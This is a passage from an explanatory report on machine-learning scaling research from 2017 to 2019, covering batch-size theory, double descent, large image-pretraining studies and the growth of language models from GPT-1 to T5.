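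| Speech recognition | 9.5% to 4% wrong characters | 14 billion characters (33 times) | 727 million (6.6 times) | 93 days |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 19.4% to 5% top-1 error | 103 million images (81 times) | 732 million (12 times) | 84 days |

Cross-entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms. The chip's speed implies that one pass for the word model takes about 390 petaflop/s-days, compared with about one for ImageNet.

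The language rows are the least reliable. They extend the 2017 lines a hundredfold or more beyond existing datasets, using a power law with no lower limit on error, toward targets chosen because they lie near that limit. If the curve flattens before reaching a target, the real requirement is larger, and possibly infinite. A better network would reduce it. The projected 146 billion parameters are close to GPT-3's 175 billion, but the projection was for a recurrent network that predicts characters, so the match is partly luck. Hestness and colleagues also urged chip designers to pay more attention to recurrent networks, just as language modeling was moving to transformers. They could use the curves to project what existing methods would require, but not to predict when those methods would change.

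They also worked out how to cut one training pass of the word model from 84 years to about a week. A leaner version of the LSTM reduced the time by a factor of nearly 12. After correcting for slower memory access, they spread the work over 2,048 chips, which brought the pass down to 7.2 days. Each parameter update would then average over 65,536 sequences of text. Others had trained image classifiers with batches of about 32,000 examples, and the team thought that batches of 32,000 to 128,000 might become feasible for this model too.

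### How many processors can share a training run?

OpenAI researchers had already found a way to check that kind of guess. In each training step, a computer calculates a *gradient*, which lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. It averages the gradient over a batch of examples and then adjusts the parameters. Many processors can share a batch, but the steps must happen one after another, so a larger batch saves time only if it makes each step more useful.

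*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) showed how to estimate the batch size beyond which adding more examples brings little benefit. Different examples give different gradients, so an average over only a few is mostly noise. As the batch grows, the average approaches the true gradient, and eventually more examples barely change it. The *gradient noise scale* estimates roughly the batch size at which this happens. In its simple form, it is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the true gradient.

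If the variances add up to 5,000 and the squared length is 5, the noise scale is 1,000 examples. In theory, a step with batch size B achieves 1/(1 + 1,000/B) of the greatest possible improvement. That is 9% with a batch of 100, 50% with 1,000, and 91% with 10,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the progress per step by about 5.5, but the next tenfold increase multiplies it by only about 1.8.

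For a whole run, McCandlish and colleagues derived this relation:

(steps/minimum steps − 1) × (examples/minimum examples − 1) = 1

They defined the *critical batch size* as the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of steps, and predicted that it would roughly equal the noise scale.

| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples processed, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
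| A tenth of critical | 11 times | 1.1 times |
| Critical | 2 times | 2 times |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 times | 11 times |

To test the prediction, they trained networks at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate separately for each. These are some of their averages over full runs:

| Task | Simple noise scale | Measured critical batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Copying images of house numbers (autoencoder) | 2 | 40 |
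| Recognizing handwritten digits | 900 | 200 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Predicting words (LSTM) | 150,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| Playing the video game Dota 2, one against one | 300,000 frames | 3,000,000 frames |

The noise scale was off by a factor of 20 for the autoencoder and 10 for Dota. The estimate is still useful when the right batch size could be anywhere from dozens to millions, especially since measuring it adds almost no computation. A run that is already spread over several processors only needs to compare the size of the gradients before and after averaging them.

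The results were encouraging for anyone planning very large runs, because the noise scale rose as the loss fell and was generally larger for harder tasks. In the word-prediction experiment, the critical batch size was 700 tokens at the start and averaged 100,000 over the run. At the same loss, LSTMs of different sizes had about the same noise scale, but the larger ones reached a lower loss and so could use larger batches. McCandlish and colleagues also noted that Dota had a noise scale about a thousand times that of Atari games, but did not need nearly a thousand times as many steps. They suggested that much of the extra compute for more powerful agents could therefore run in parallel, although comparing two kinds of game is weak evidence for that.

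The same formula can be applied to Baidu's plan for a week-long pass, which used batches of 65,536 sequences. Even at only 20 words per sequence, each batch would contain 1.3 million words, about 13 times the critical size that OpenAI measured. A run like that would process about 14 times the minimum amount of text. The true multiple would probably be smaller, because the critical size grows as the model improves, but one pass might well not be enough.

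The noise scale can't predict what loss a network will reach or how large the network should be. The theory covers training loss, not generalization, and the measurement depends on a well-tuned learning rate. McCandlish and colleagues said their larger aim was to understand how learning scales with compute and data, and they cited the 2017 Baidu paper as work on the same question. They credited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, with initial ideas for the project. McCandlish and his two coauthors later worked on OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws.

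### Must very large networks overfit?

Plans for huge networks contradicted a standard lesson of statistics, which holds that a model's error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as the model grows. The error first falls because the model captures more of the real pattern, then rises because it starts to fit accidents in the training data, so a model of intermediate size does best. By 2018, many people who trained neural networks had stopped believing this because their largest networks often did best, but they had no good explanation for why the lesson was wrong.

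In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues found that the U is only the first part of a longer curve, called *double descent*. In one experiment, they trained a simple type of network on 10,000 handwritten digits and varied its number of features, which are fixed patterns whose weights the network learns. The test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the network could only just fit every training example and was useless for classifying new digits. With still more features, the error fell again, eventually below the bottom of the U.

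They argue that a network at the peak has essentially one way to fit all the data, usually a contorted one. A larger network has many ways, and training tends to find a smooth one. They illustrated this by fitting curves to ten points. Both curves passed through all ten, but the one with 40 features swung about between the points, while the one with 4,000 looked much smoother.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same shape in modern image networks and in transformers trained to translate. They proposed that the error peaks when the number of training examples is close to the network's *effective model complexity*, the largest number of examples that the training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Longer training raises this complexity, so the error can also fall, rise and fall again during a single run.

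More data moves the peak toward larger networks, which can leave a particular network worse off. Some transformers did worse with 18,000 sentence pairs than with 4,000. This makes it harder to extrapolate a learning curve, because under the usual power law, more data always helps. But the effect was strongest when the researchers had deliberately mislabeled some of the training data. When they stopped training at the best moment, the effect mostly disappeared, and they found no case in which more data hurt.

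Rosenfeld and colleagues mention in a footnote that enlarging a network eventually increased its error, at a point that varied by dataset. The error their formula predicts can only fall or stay level as the network grows, so the formula can't reproduce that rise or a double descent peak.

Double descent weakened the claim that very large networks must overfit, but it doesn't predict how much a larger network will gain. It also had limited relevance to the largest projects, because Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet perfectly might take about a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet networks had. The old U-shaped curve was still the better guide for those networks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models, possibly because of how researchers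 train them. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that simple linear models show double descent too.

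## What did training on hundreds of millions of images show?

The image experiments described so far used at most the roughly 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet. Google and Facebook had far larger collections, and between 2017 and 2019 they trained networks on hundreds of millions and then billions of images. Nobody had labeled these images by hand, so many of the labels were wrong. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether *pretraining* on these images would help with other tasks. A pretrained network first learns from a large general dataset, and *fine-tuning* then trains it more briefly on a smaller dataset for a specific task.

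### Google's 300 million images

Chips and networks had improved greatly since 2012, but in 2017 most vision researchers still pretrained on the same million photographs. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of using a dataset about 300 times larger. Their title refers to the 2009 essay by Halevy and colleagues.

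The dataset, JFT-300M, was closely related to the data behind Google's image search. An algorithm had labeled its 300 million images with 18,291 categories, using web pages, the links between them and feedback from users. About 20% of the labels were wrong. Tortoises, for example, got mixed up with tortoise-shell glasses. The categories were also uneven in size, with over 2 million pictures of flowers but only 131 of train conductors.

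Sun and colleagues trained a 101-layer ResNet on JFT-300M for two months on 50 GPUs, then fine-tuned it for several tasks. In object detection, a network finds each object in a picture and draws a box around it. Average precision, the score for this task, runs from 0 to 100 and depends on both correct labels and accurate boxes. COCO and PASCAL VOC are standard collections of photographs with hand-drawn boxes.

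| Test | Without JFT | Pretrained on JFT | Pretrained on ImageNet, then JFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification (% correct) | 77.5 | 79.2 | not given |
| COCO object detection | 34.3 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| PASCAL VOC object detection | 76.3 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| COCO human poses | 62.4 | 64.8 | 64.4 |

Memorization doesn't explain the gains. JFT contained near-duplicates of 5,536 of the 50,000 ImageNet test photographs, but removing those photographs from the test changed accuracy by only 0.1 points.

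The team also pretrained networks on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images. The COCO detection score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of images. The number of categories mattered much less. With 30 million images, the network scored 31.9 if it had learned all 18,000 or so categories and 31.2 if it had learned only those that matched ImageNet categories.

Sun and colleagues described "modest performance improvements" for exponential increases in data. They thought they had underestimated the benefit, because they had taken their training settings from work on a million images and had time for only four of the ten planned passes through the data.

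### A logarithm or a power law?

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu cited this result five months later and wrote that Sun and colleagues "curiously" concluded that accuracy rises logarithmically. They didn't explain why they used that word, but they had measured a power law on ImageNet themselves, with an exponent of −0.309. A logarithmic rise, like the one Banko and Brill had found in 2001, also has to stop before accuracy reaches 100%.

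Under a logarithmic law, each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of percentage points to the accuracy, while under a power law the gain in points gets smaller each time. Here is an invented case in which the two laws agree at 10 million and 300 million images:

| Images | Error if accuracy rises logarithmically | Error under a power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 30 million | 28.1% | 27.9% |
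| 100 million | 25.9% | 25.8% |
| 300 million | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 9 billion | 18.0% | 19.2% |
| 270 billion | 12.0% | 15.4% |
| 243 trillion | 0% | 9.8% |

The two columns never differ by more than 0.2 points over the range that Sun and colleagues tested. Four noisy measurements could hardly tell them apart, although their predictions for much larger datasets differ greatly.

The algebra explains why. Suppose the error is e at some starting size m₀. A power law with exponent b gives e × (m/m₀)^b, which expands to

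e × [1 + b ln(m/m₀) + (b ln(m/m₀))²/2 + …]

The first two terms form a logarithmic law, so the two laws differ noticeably only when the third term is large. In the invented case, b is about −0.066 and the data grows 30-fold, so the third term is only about 2.5% of the starting error. With Baidu's exponent of −0.309, the third term would be 55%, and laws that agreed at both ends of the range would differ by more than two points in the middle. The laws are hard to tell apart here because the error falls so slowly as the data grows.

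The two teams also measured different things. Baidu trained and tested its networks on the same task, and varied the amount of data for that task. Sun and colleagues varied the pretraining data and kept the fine-tuning data fixed. Their detector already did fairly well without JFT, and they measured average precision, which isn't an error rate. Their straight line and Baidu's power law can therefore both be accurate.

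### Facebook's billions of hashtags

In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues at Facebook trained networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images. Hashtags cost nothing to collect, but they are unreliable labels. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) points out that some hashtags, such as #repost, don't describe the picture, and that people leave out most of what a picture contains.

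The researchers did very little to clean the data. They chose a list of hashtags, downloaded images that carried them, and merged synonyms such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos. To measure the effect of wrong labels, they replaced some hashtags with random ones. Replacing 10% lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two.

Larger networks benefited more from pretraining. Without it, accuracy on ImageNet stopped rising at about 79.6%, and networks with more than 193 million parameters did no better. After pretraining on 940 million Instagram images, accuracy reached 84.2% with 193 million parameters, 85.1% with 466 million, and 85.4% with 829 million, a record at the time.

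Accuracy again rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training images, and it rose faster for larger networks. The gains shrank on the easier tests as accuracy neared its maximum. They also shrank between 1 billion and 3.5 billion images on harder tests, where accuracy was still far from its maximum. Mahajan and colleagues thought their networks were too small for so much data, which would explain the slowdown on the harder tests, but they didn't test whether larger networks would remove it.

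The choice of hashtags mattered about as much as the number of images. One list had about 1,500 hashtags that matched ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and another had 17,000 covering a much wider range of nouns. With the same number of images, the short list worked better on the standard ImageNet test. When the pretrained network was frozen and only a final layer was trained on ImageNet, 940 million images with the short list gave 83.3% accuracy, nearly as good as the 83.6% from 3.5 billion images with the long list. On a harder version of ImageNet with 9,000 categories, the long list was better by about seven percentage points.

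Object detection improved less. The best COCO score rose from 43.7 to 45.2, and the smallest network gained little or got worse. Pretraining on hashtags lowered the score for locating points on the human body from 67.0 to 65.3, probably because a hashtag gives some idea of what is in a picture but not where it is.

### Why a small network or a short run can hide the gain

In December 2019, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues at Google released *Big Transfer (BiT)*, a more careful study of how data, network size and training time interact. They trained ResNets of five sizes on three datasets: standard ImageNet, the larger public collection ImageNet-21k, and JFT-300M. The ImageNet scores below come from a network with 928 million parameters.

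| Pretraining data | Images | ImageNet accuracy | COCO object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 81.3% | 41.7 |
| ImageNet-21k | 14.2 million | 85.4% | 43.2 |
| JFT-300M | 300 million | 87.5% | 43.8 |

The smallest network, however, could do worse after pretraining on JFT than after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which has a twentieth as many images. A laboratory that tested only that network would have concluded that more data had stopped helping. Larger networks brought much less benefit when pretrained on standard ImageNet alone, so a laboratory that used only that dataset could have underestimated the value of larger networks.

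Training too briefly could also hide the benefit of a larger dataset. The usual ImageNet schedule processes about 100 million images, counting repeats. When Kolesnikov and colleagues used the same amount of computation on ImageNet-21k, the network did worse on ImageNet than one trained on the smaller dataset. It did clearly better only when they trained it three or ten times as long. On JFT, one network seemed not to improve even over eight GPU-weeks, but had obviously improved after eight GPU-months. Their final JFT run made 40 passes through the data, or about 12 billion images, roughly 100 times the usual schedule.

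Short runs would also have led to the wrong choice of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Weaker weight decay made the network learn faster at first but left it worse at the end.

These results support Sun and colleagues' suspicion that they had underestimated JFT, which added 1.7 points to ImageNet accuracy in 2017 and about six in 2019. The Google team also beat Facebook's record with about a third as many images, but they tested their network on higher-resolution images, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

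Pretraining helped most when the final task had few examples. With ten labeled photographs per category, the JFT network reached 76.8% on ImageNet, close to what Sun and colleagues' network had reached when trained from scratch on the full dataset. On full ImageNet, there was little room to improve. When people reviewed the network's mistakes, they clearly preferred the official label to the network's answer in only 19% of cases.

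### Where pretraining did not help

In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) questioned whether object detectors needed pretraining at all. He and Girshick had also worked on the Instagram pretraining study. The three trained the same detector on COCO with and without ImageNet pretraining, and trained the version without it for much longer.

| COCO training images | Detection score with ImageNet pretraining | Score without |
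|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Pretraining saved time but did not improve the final score unless there were fewer than 10,000 images, in which case it helped a great deal. Most earlier comparisons missed this because they stopped training too soon, which made the networks without pretraining look worse than they were.

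Kaiming He and colleagues noted that Instagram pretraining, with about 3,000 times as many images as ImageNet, had added only about 1.5 points on COCO. They argued that money for improving a detector is usually better spent on labeled detection examples. That is a good objection to the idea that ever larger classification datasets would "solve" vision, but not to scale in general. More data for the right task helped a lot in their own experiments, where going from 10,000 to 118,000 COCO images raised the score by about 15 points.

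*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) found a similar limit in classification. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 comparisons but barely helped with identifying models of cars and aircraft. On aircraft, one network reached 89.0% accuracy with ImageNet pretraining and 88.8% without it.

The most direct challenge came from Ngiam, Peng and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Adaptive Transfer Learning with Specialist Models*, who worked at Google and had access to JFT. They compared pretraining on all of JFT with pretraining on the part most relevant to the final task. For Birdsnap, a test with 500 species of bird, they got these results:

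| Pretraining | Accuracy, standard network | Accuracy, network with over 550 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All of JFT (300 million images) | 74.2% | 80.3% |
| Only JFT's birds (5.4 million images) | 80.7% | 85.5% |
| All of ImageNet (1.2 million images) | 77.2% | 80.8% |
| None | 75.2% | not given |

For the standard network, pretraining on all 300 million JFT images gave worse results than no pretraining. On every task tested, pretraining on some relevant subset of JFT worked better than pretraining on the full dataset.

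They also developed a way to choose the data automatically. They ran the bird photographs through a network pretrained on all of JFT and recorded how often it predicted each JFT label. Each label's weight was its share of the predictions divided by its share of JFT. If a label made up 5% of the predictions but only 0.1% of JFT, its images would appear 50 times as often in the next network's training data as in a random sample. With this method, the standard network reached 81.7% on Birdsnap, slightly better than with the hand-picked bird images.

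Some of this result probably comes from short training. The large network processed about 512 million images, which is less than two passes through JFT but about 95 passes through the bird images. On Oxford-IIIT Pets, a test of cat and dog breeds, Ngiam and colleagues reached 92.5% and 94.5% with all of JFT, and 97.1% with their selected data. Kolesnikov and colleagues later reached 96.6% with a still larger network trained for 40 passes through all of JFT. The systems differed in other ways too, but the larger network and much longer training seem to have recovered most of the accuracy lost to irrelevant data. Selecting relevant data achieved the same thing with far less computation, but it required a separate pretraining run for each task.

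### Private data

Almost nobody outside the two companies could check the main results. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) explains that JFT-300M was internal to Google, and that researchers could look at public Instagram images but not collect them in bulk. Mahajan and colleagues admitted that other groups could not replicate their work, but argued that publishing it was better than keeping it private.

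The results have some value even without replication, because two competing companies, using different images and different kinds of labels, both found that larger datasets helped and that larger networks benefited more. ImageNet-21k was public, and Kolesnikov and colleagues planned to release the network they had trained on it, so others could check the step from 1.28 million to 14.2 million images. But the exact shape of the curve beyond that depended on a few runs that only the companies could repeat.

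### Vision scaling since 2020

Later researchers moved from ResNets to vision transformers, which apply the design behind large language models to pieces of an image. According to *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025), studies of these networks found a "double-saturating power law", a power law that flattens at both ends. Such a curve can easily look logarithmic in the middle. The same studies found that large networks kept gaining from more data while small ones soon stopped, much as Kolesnikov and colleagues had reported.

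Better performance in pretraining doesn't always carry over to other tasks. Across more than 4,800 experiments with networks of up to 10 billion parameters, *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* reports that performance on other image tasks levels off as pretraining accuracy rises. Researchers still disagree about how well they understand scaling in vision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes image recognition among the tasks that improve predictably with compute, but *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) calls a definitive answer for visual pretraining "more elusive" than for language.

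Some of the largest vision models now learn without any labels. *DINOv3* (2025) describes one such method, which relies on carefully selected images and techniques that keep large training runs stable. Its largest network has 7 billion parameters and, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), trained on 1.689 billion images selected from public Instagram posts. This network has over eight times as many parameters as Facebook's largest in 2018, but trained on about half as many images as Facebook's largest run that year.

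*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) uses much larger datasets to train networks on images paired with text. Its largest network processed 100 billion examples in each of the runs below, so in a run with only 1 billion different images, it processed each one about 100 times.

| Test | 1 billion different images | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
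| ImageNet, with no training on its examples | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Matching COCO photographs to captions | 51.4 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| Locating photographs from the DollarStreet collection, ten examples each | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |

The first tenfold increase helped on all three tests. Repetition of images in the smaller dataset probably explains part of this gain, because with 1 billion images the ImageNet score had begun to fall by the end of training. The second increase added almost nothing on ImageNet and slightly lowered the caption score. On DollarStreet, which contains photographs of home life around the world, the two increases added 5.5 and 5.4 points, close to the logarithmic trend that Sun and colleagues reported in 2017.

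## How did language models grow from GPT-1 to T5, and what did size buy?

Language models can learn by predicting the next word of any document, so they don't need labels like those Google and Facebook attached to their images. Between June 2018 and October 2019, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia scaled language models from 117 million to 11 billion parameters, an almost hundredfold increase.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training text | Main result |
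|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (OpenAI) | June 2018 | 117 million | Books; less text than BERT | Beat the previous best on 9 of 12 tasks |
| BERT-Large (Google) | October 2018 | 340 million | 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia | 80.5 on GLUE, against 72.8 for GPT-1 |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of web pages | Beat the previous best on 7 of 8 language-modeling datasets without training on them |
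| Megatron-LM (Nvidia) | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | 174 GB of web pages, news, stories and Wikipedia | Perplexity of 10.8 on WikiText-103, against a previous best of 15.8 |
| T5 (Google) | October 2019 | 11 billion | 750 GB of filtered web pages | 88.9 on SuperGLUE, against 89.8 for people |

GLUE averages the scores on nine tests of language understanding, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. SuperGLUE is its harder successor. The figures for Megatron-LM and T5 come from revised versions of their papers.

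### Predicting the next word

In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pretrained GPT-1 on a large body of text, then fine-tuned it on labeled examples of a single task. During pretraining, the model gave a probability to every possible next token at each point in the text, and training reduced its cross-entropy loss. They report in the abstract that one general design beat the best existing systems on 9 of 12 tasks, with a gain of 8.9 points in commonsense reasoning.

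Language-model papers usually report *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of that loss. A loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, meaning the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity makes small improvements look larger. When the loss falls by 10%, from 3.0 to 2.7, perplexity falls by 26%, from 20.1 to 14.9.

### Why the transformer made large runs practical

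An LSTM can't start a step until it has finished the previous one. A transformer uses *self-attention* instead. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes self-attention as replacing each element of a sequence with a weighted average of the others. The network computes the weights from the tokens. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the network can give "trophy" a large weight when updating "it", however many words lie between them.

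During training, the whole passage is available from the start, so a transformer can process every position at once. A mask stops each position from using later tokens, which include the one it has to predict. A passage of 1,024 tokens, the length GPT-2 used, provides about a thousand predictions in parallel. Most of the work consists of large matrix multiplications, which GPUs and Google's TPU chips do efficiently. A trained transformer still has to write text one token at a time, so the parallelism helps mainly in training. Transformers are also easy to enlarge, because they are stacks of nearly identical layers that engineers can widen or add to.

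### BERT

A next-word model uses only the text to the left, even when the whole sentence is available. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) removed this restriction by hiding words. During training, the model predicts a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens from the text on both sides. Given "The cat ___ on the mat", it can use "mat" as well as "cat". Without the blank, a network that uses text from both sides would indirectly have access to the word it was supposed to predict.

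Real tasks don't contain these blanks, so the procedure blanks out only 80% of the chosen tokens, replaces 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The method suits judging or labeling existing text but is much less natural for writing new text.

Devlin and colleagues made their smaller model, BERT-Base, the same size as GPT-1 so they could compare the two. Across eight GLUE tests, GPT-1 averaged 75.1, BERT-Base 79.6 and BERT-Large 82.1. So 4.5 of the 7 points between GPT-1 and BERT-Large came without any increase in size. Some of those 4.5 points probably came from BERT's larger dataset, but the masked-word objective mattered too. A left-to-right version trained on BERT's own data scored about ten points lower than a masked version on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in Wikipedia passages.

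They also trained BERT at several sizes with the same procedure. The heads listed in the table are the attention calculations that each layer runs in parallel. The MNLI task is to determine whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and the MRPC task is to determine whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Layers | Width | Heads | Perplexity on hidden words | MNLI accuracy | MRPC accuracy |
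|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 768 | 12 | 5.84 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| 6 | 768 | 3 | 5.24 | 80.6% | 82.2% |
| 6 | 768 | 12 | 4.68 | 81.9% | 84.8% |
| 12 (BERT-Base) | 768 | 12 | 3.99 | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| 12 | 1,024 | 16 | 3.54 | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| 24 (BERT-Large) | 1,024 | 16 | 3.23 | 86.6% | 87.8% |

Surprisingly, the network with 340 million parameters did better than all the smaller ones even on MRPC, a task with only 3,600 labeled examples, which a network that large might have been expected to memorize. Earlier studies had found mixed results from enlarging pretrained language models. Devlin and colleagues suggested the reason was that those studies had used the pretrained network only as a source of fixed features, whereas fine-tuning adjusts the whole network and adds very few new parameters.

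In the two six-layer rows, going from 3 heads to 12 lowered perplexity from 5.24 to 4.68 while barely changing the number of parameters, so parameter count alone doesn't explain the differences in perplexity.

### GPT-2's four sizes

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes GPT-2, which has almost the same design as GPT-1. OpenAI trained it at four sizes and at first withheld the largest. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could do tasks *zero-shot*, with no training on labeled examples. Web pages contain many accidental demonstrations of tasks, such as a French sentence followed by "which translates as" and the English version. A model that can translate will predict the end of that passage better than one that can't.

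To get varied text of reasonable quality, they collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. That gave about 8 million documents after cleaning, and they removed Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. The table shows some of their zero-shot results. WikiText-103 is a set of Wikipedia articles. In LAMBADA, the model must use a long context to predict the last word of a passage, and in the Children's Book Test it must choose a missing word from ten options.

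| Parameters | WikiText-103 perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Children's Book Test, common nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 37.50 | 46.0% | 87.7% |
| 345 million | 26.37 | 55.5% | 92.4% |
| 762 million | 22.05 | 60.1% | 93.5% |
| 1,542 million | 17.48 | 63.2% | 93.3% |
| Previous best system | 18.3 | 59.2% | 85.7% |

If we convert the WikiText-103 perplexities back into losses and plot them against model size on logarithmic axes, the slope is about −0.09 over the whole range. Between neighboring sizes it is −0.09, −0.07 and −0.11, so the line is uneven but doesn't flatten. The common-noun scores do level off, but by then they had little room left to improve.

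GPT-2's results on practical tasks ranged from respectable to very poor. It scored 55 in reading comprehension, compared with 89 for people, and matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. It wrote summaries when the team added "TL;DR:" after an article, but they scored only slightly better than three sentences picked at random. Its French-to-English translation scored 11.5, compared with 33.5 for the best system that learned without paired examples. Even that score was unexpected, because the team had filtered out non-English pages, leaving only about 10 MB of French in the training text.

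GPT-2 answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, while the smallest model got less than 1%. Size brought a fivefold improvement, but GPT-2 was still far behind systems that could search for documents, which answered 30% to 50%.

Radford, Wu and colleagues also reported that GPT-2 "still underfits WebText", its training set. GPT-2 predicted new text about as well as its training text, and performance on both improved together as the model grew. Its loss on new text was still falling when they stopped training. The model therefore had room to improve through more parameters or longer training, but they couldn't tell from the experiment which would take less compute. They compared their results with Baidu's 2017 curves and thought that similar trends continued beyond a billion parameters, though with much more noise across tasks.

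### Splitting a model across GPUs

By 2019, the largest models were reaching the limits of a single GPU's memory. During training, the GPU has to hold the parameters and the extra numbers that an optimizer such as Adam keeps for each one. Splitting a batch across GPUs doesn't help, because each GPU still needs a complete copy of the model.

In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) split every layer across several GPUs. Part of a transformer layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. If each GPU computed only part of the sum for each output of the first matrix, the GPUs would have to exchange results before applying the function. For example, suppose the function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and two GPUs hold partial sums of 3 and −2. Applying the function to the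 total gives 1, but applying it on each GPU and then adding the results gives 3.

Megatron-LM avoids that exchange by splitting the first matrix by columns, so each GPU computes the complete sums for its own share of the outputs and can apply the function immediately. It splits the second matrix by rows, so each GPU can continue with the outputs it already has, and the GPUs then add their results in one exchange. The attention heads are easier to split, since each GPU can take a few of them. Each layer needs only two exchanges while the model makes its predictions and two more while it computes the gradient.

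Shoeybi and colleagues trained the 8.3-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs, running 64 copies of the model with each copy split across 8 GPUs. A single GPU training a smaller model had sustained 39 trillion operations a second, so 512 GPUs would ideally sustain about 20,000 trillion. The 512 GPUs achieved 15,100 trillion, 76% of the ideal. By the researchers' timings, the full run took about nine days, or roughly 13 years of GPU time.

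| Parameters | WikiText-103 perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 19.31 | 45.2% |
| 2.5 billion | 12.76 | 61.7% |
| 8.3 billion | 10.81 | 66.5% |

The slope of the loss on WikiText-103 is −0.077 for the first increase in model size and −0.056 for the second. The curve may be starting to bend, but the limited data could be the cause, since all three models trained for the same number of steps on the same text, and Rosenfeld and colleagues had found that error levels off when data is fixed. Irreducible error could also be the cause, and three points are too few to tell which.

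### How should T5 spend four times the compute?

T5 treats every task as producing output text from input text. For translation, the input might be "translate English to German: That is good." and the target output "Das ist gut." This let Raffel and colleagues use the same model and training procedure for every task, which made it easier to isolate the effect of each change.

The T5 paper, "Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer", compared five ways to use four times as much compute. The experiment started from a model with 220 million parameters.

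| Use of the extra compute | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE | English–German translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 27.0 |
| Four times the training steps | 85.3 | 82.5 | 74.7 | 27.1 |
| Four times the batch size | 84.6 | 82.5 | 74.6 | 27.1 |
| Twice the parameters, twice the steps | 86.2 | 84.2 | 77.2 | 27.5 |
| Four times the parameters | 85.9 | 83.9 | 78.0 | 27.5 |
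| Four separate models, averaged | 84.8 | 83.1 | 71.7 | 28.1 |

In the T5 experiments, a larger model generally did better than the original model trained for longer. It made little difference whether all the extra compute went to parameters or was split between parameters and training steps. Averaging the predictions of four models worked best for translation but hardly helped on SuperGLUE. These experiments are better evidence about size than a comparison of GPT-2 with BERT, because the data and design stayed the same. But they cover only one compute budget, and the baseline trained on only a quarter as much text as BERT. The best split could easily be different for a model that had already trained for longer.

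Raffel and colleagues then trained T5 at sizes up to 11 billion parameters on about 1 trillion tokens. The largest version raised the best SuperGLUE score from 84.6 to 88.9, almost equal to the human score of 89.8. SuperGLUE averages several tests, and the gap between T5 and people varied widely among them. T5 did much better than people on two reading-comprehension tests, which the researchers took as a sign that the scoring might favor machines. On two others, people scored 100% while T5 scored 94.8% and 93.8%. Critics doubted that high scores on tests like these required much understanding.

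The T5 team compared three models with 220 million parameters each to find out how much of T5's success came from scale. The baseline scored 71.4 on SuperGLUE. Training it on about 30 times as many tokens raised the score to 73.9. Adding T5's changes unrelated to scale, such as hiding runs of consecutive tokens and mixing labeled tasks into pretraining, raised it to 75.6. These changes contributed about two-fifths of the total gain.

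### BERT was undertrained

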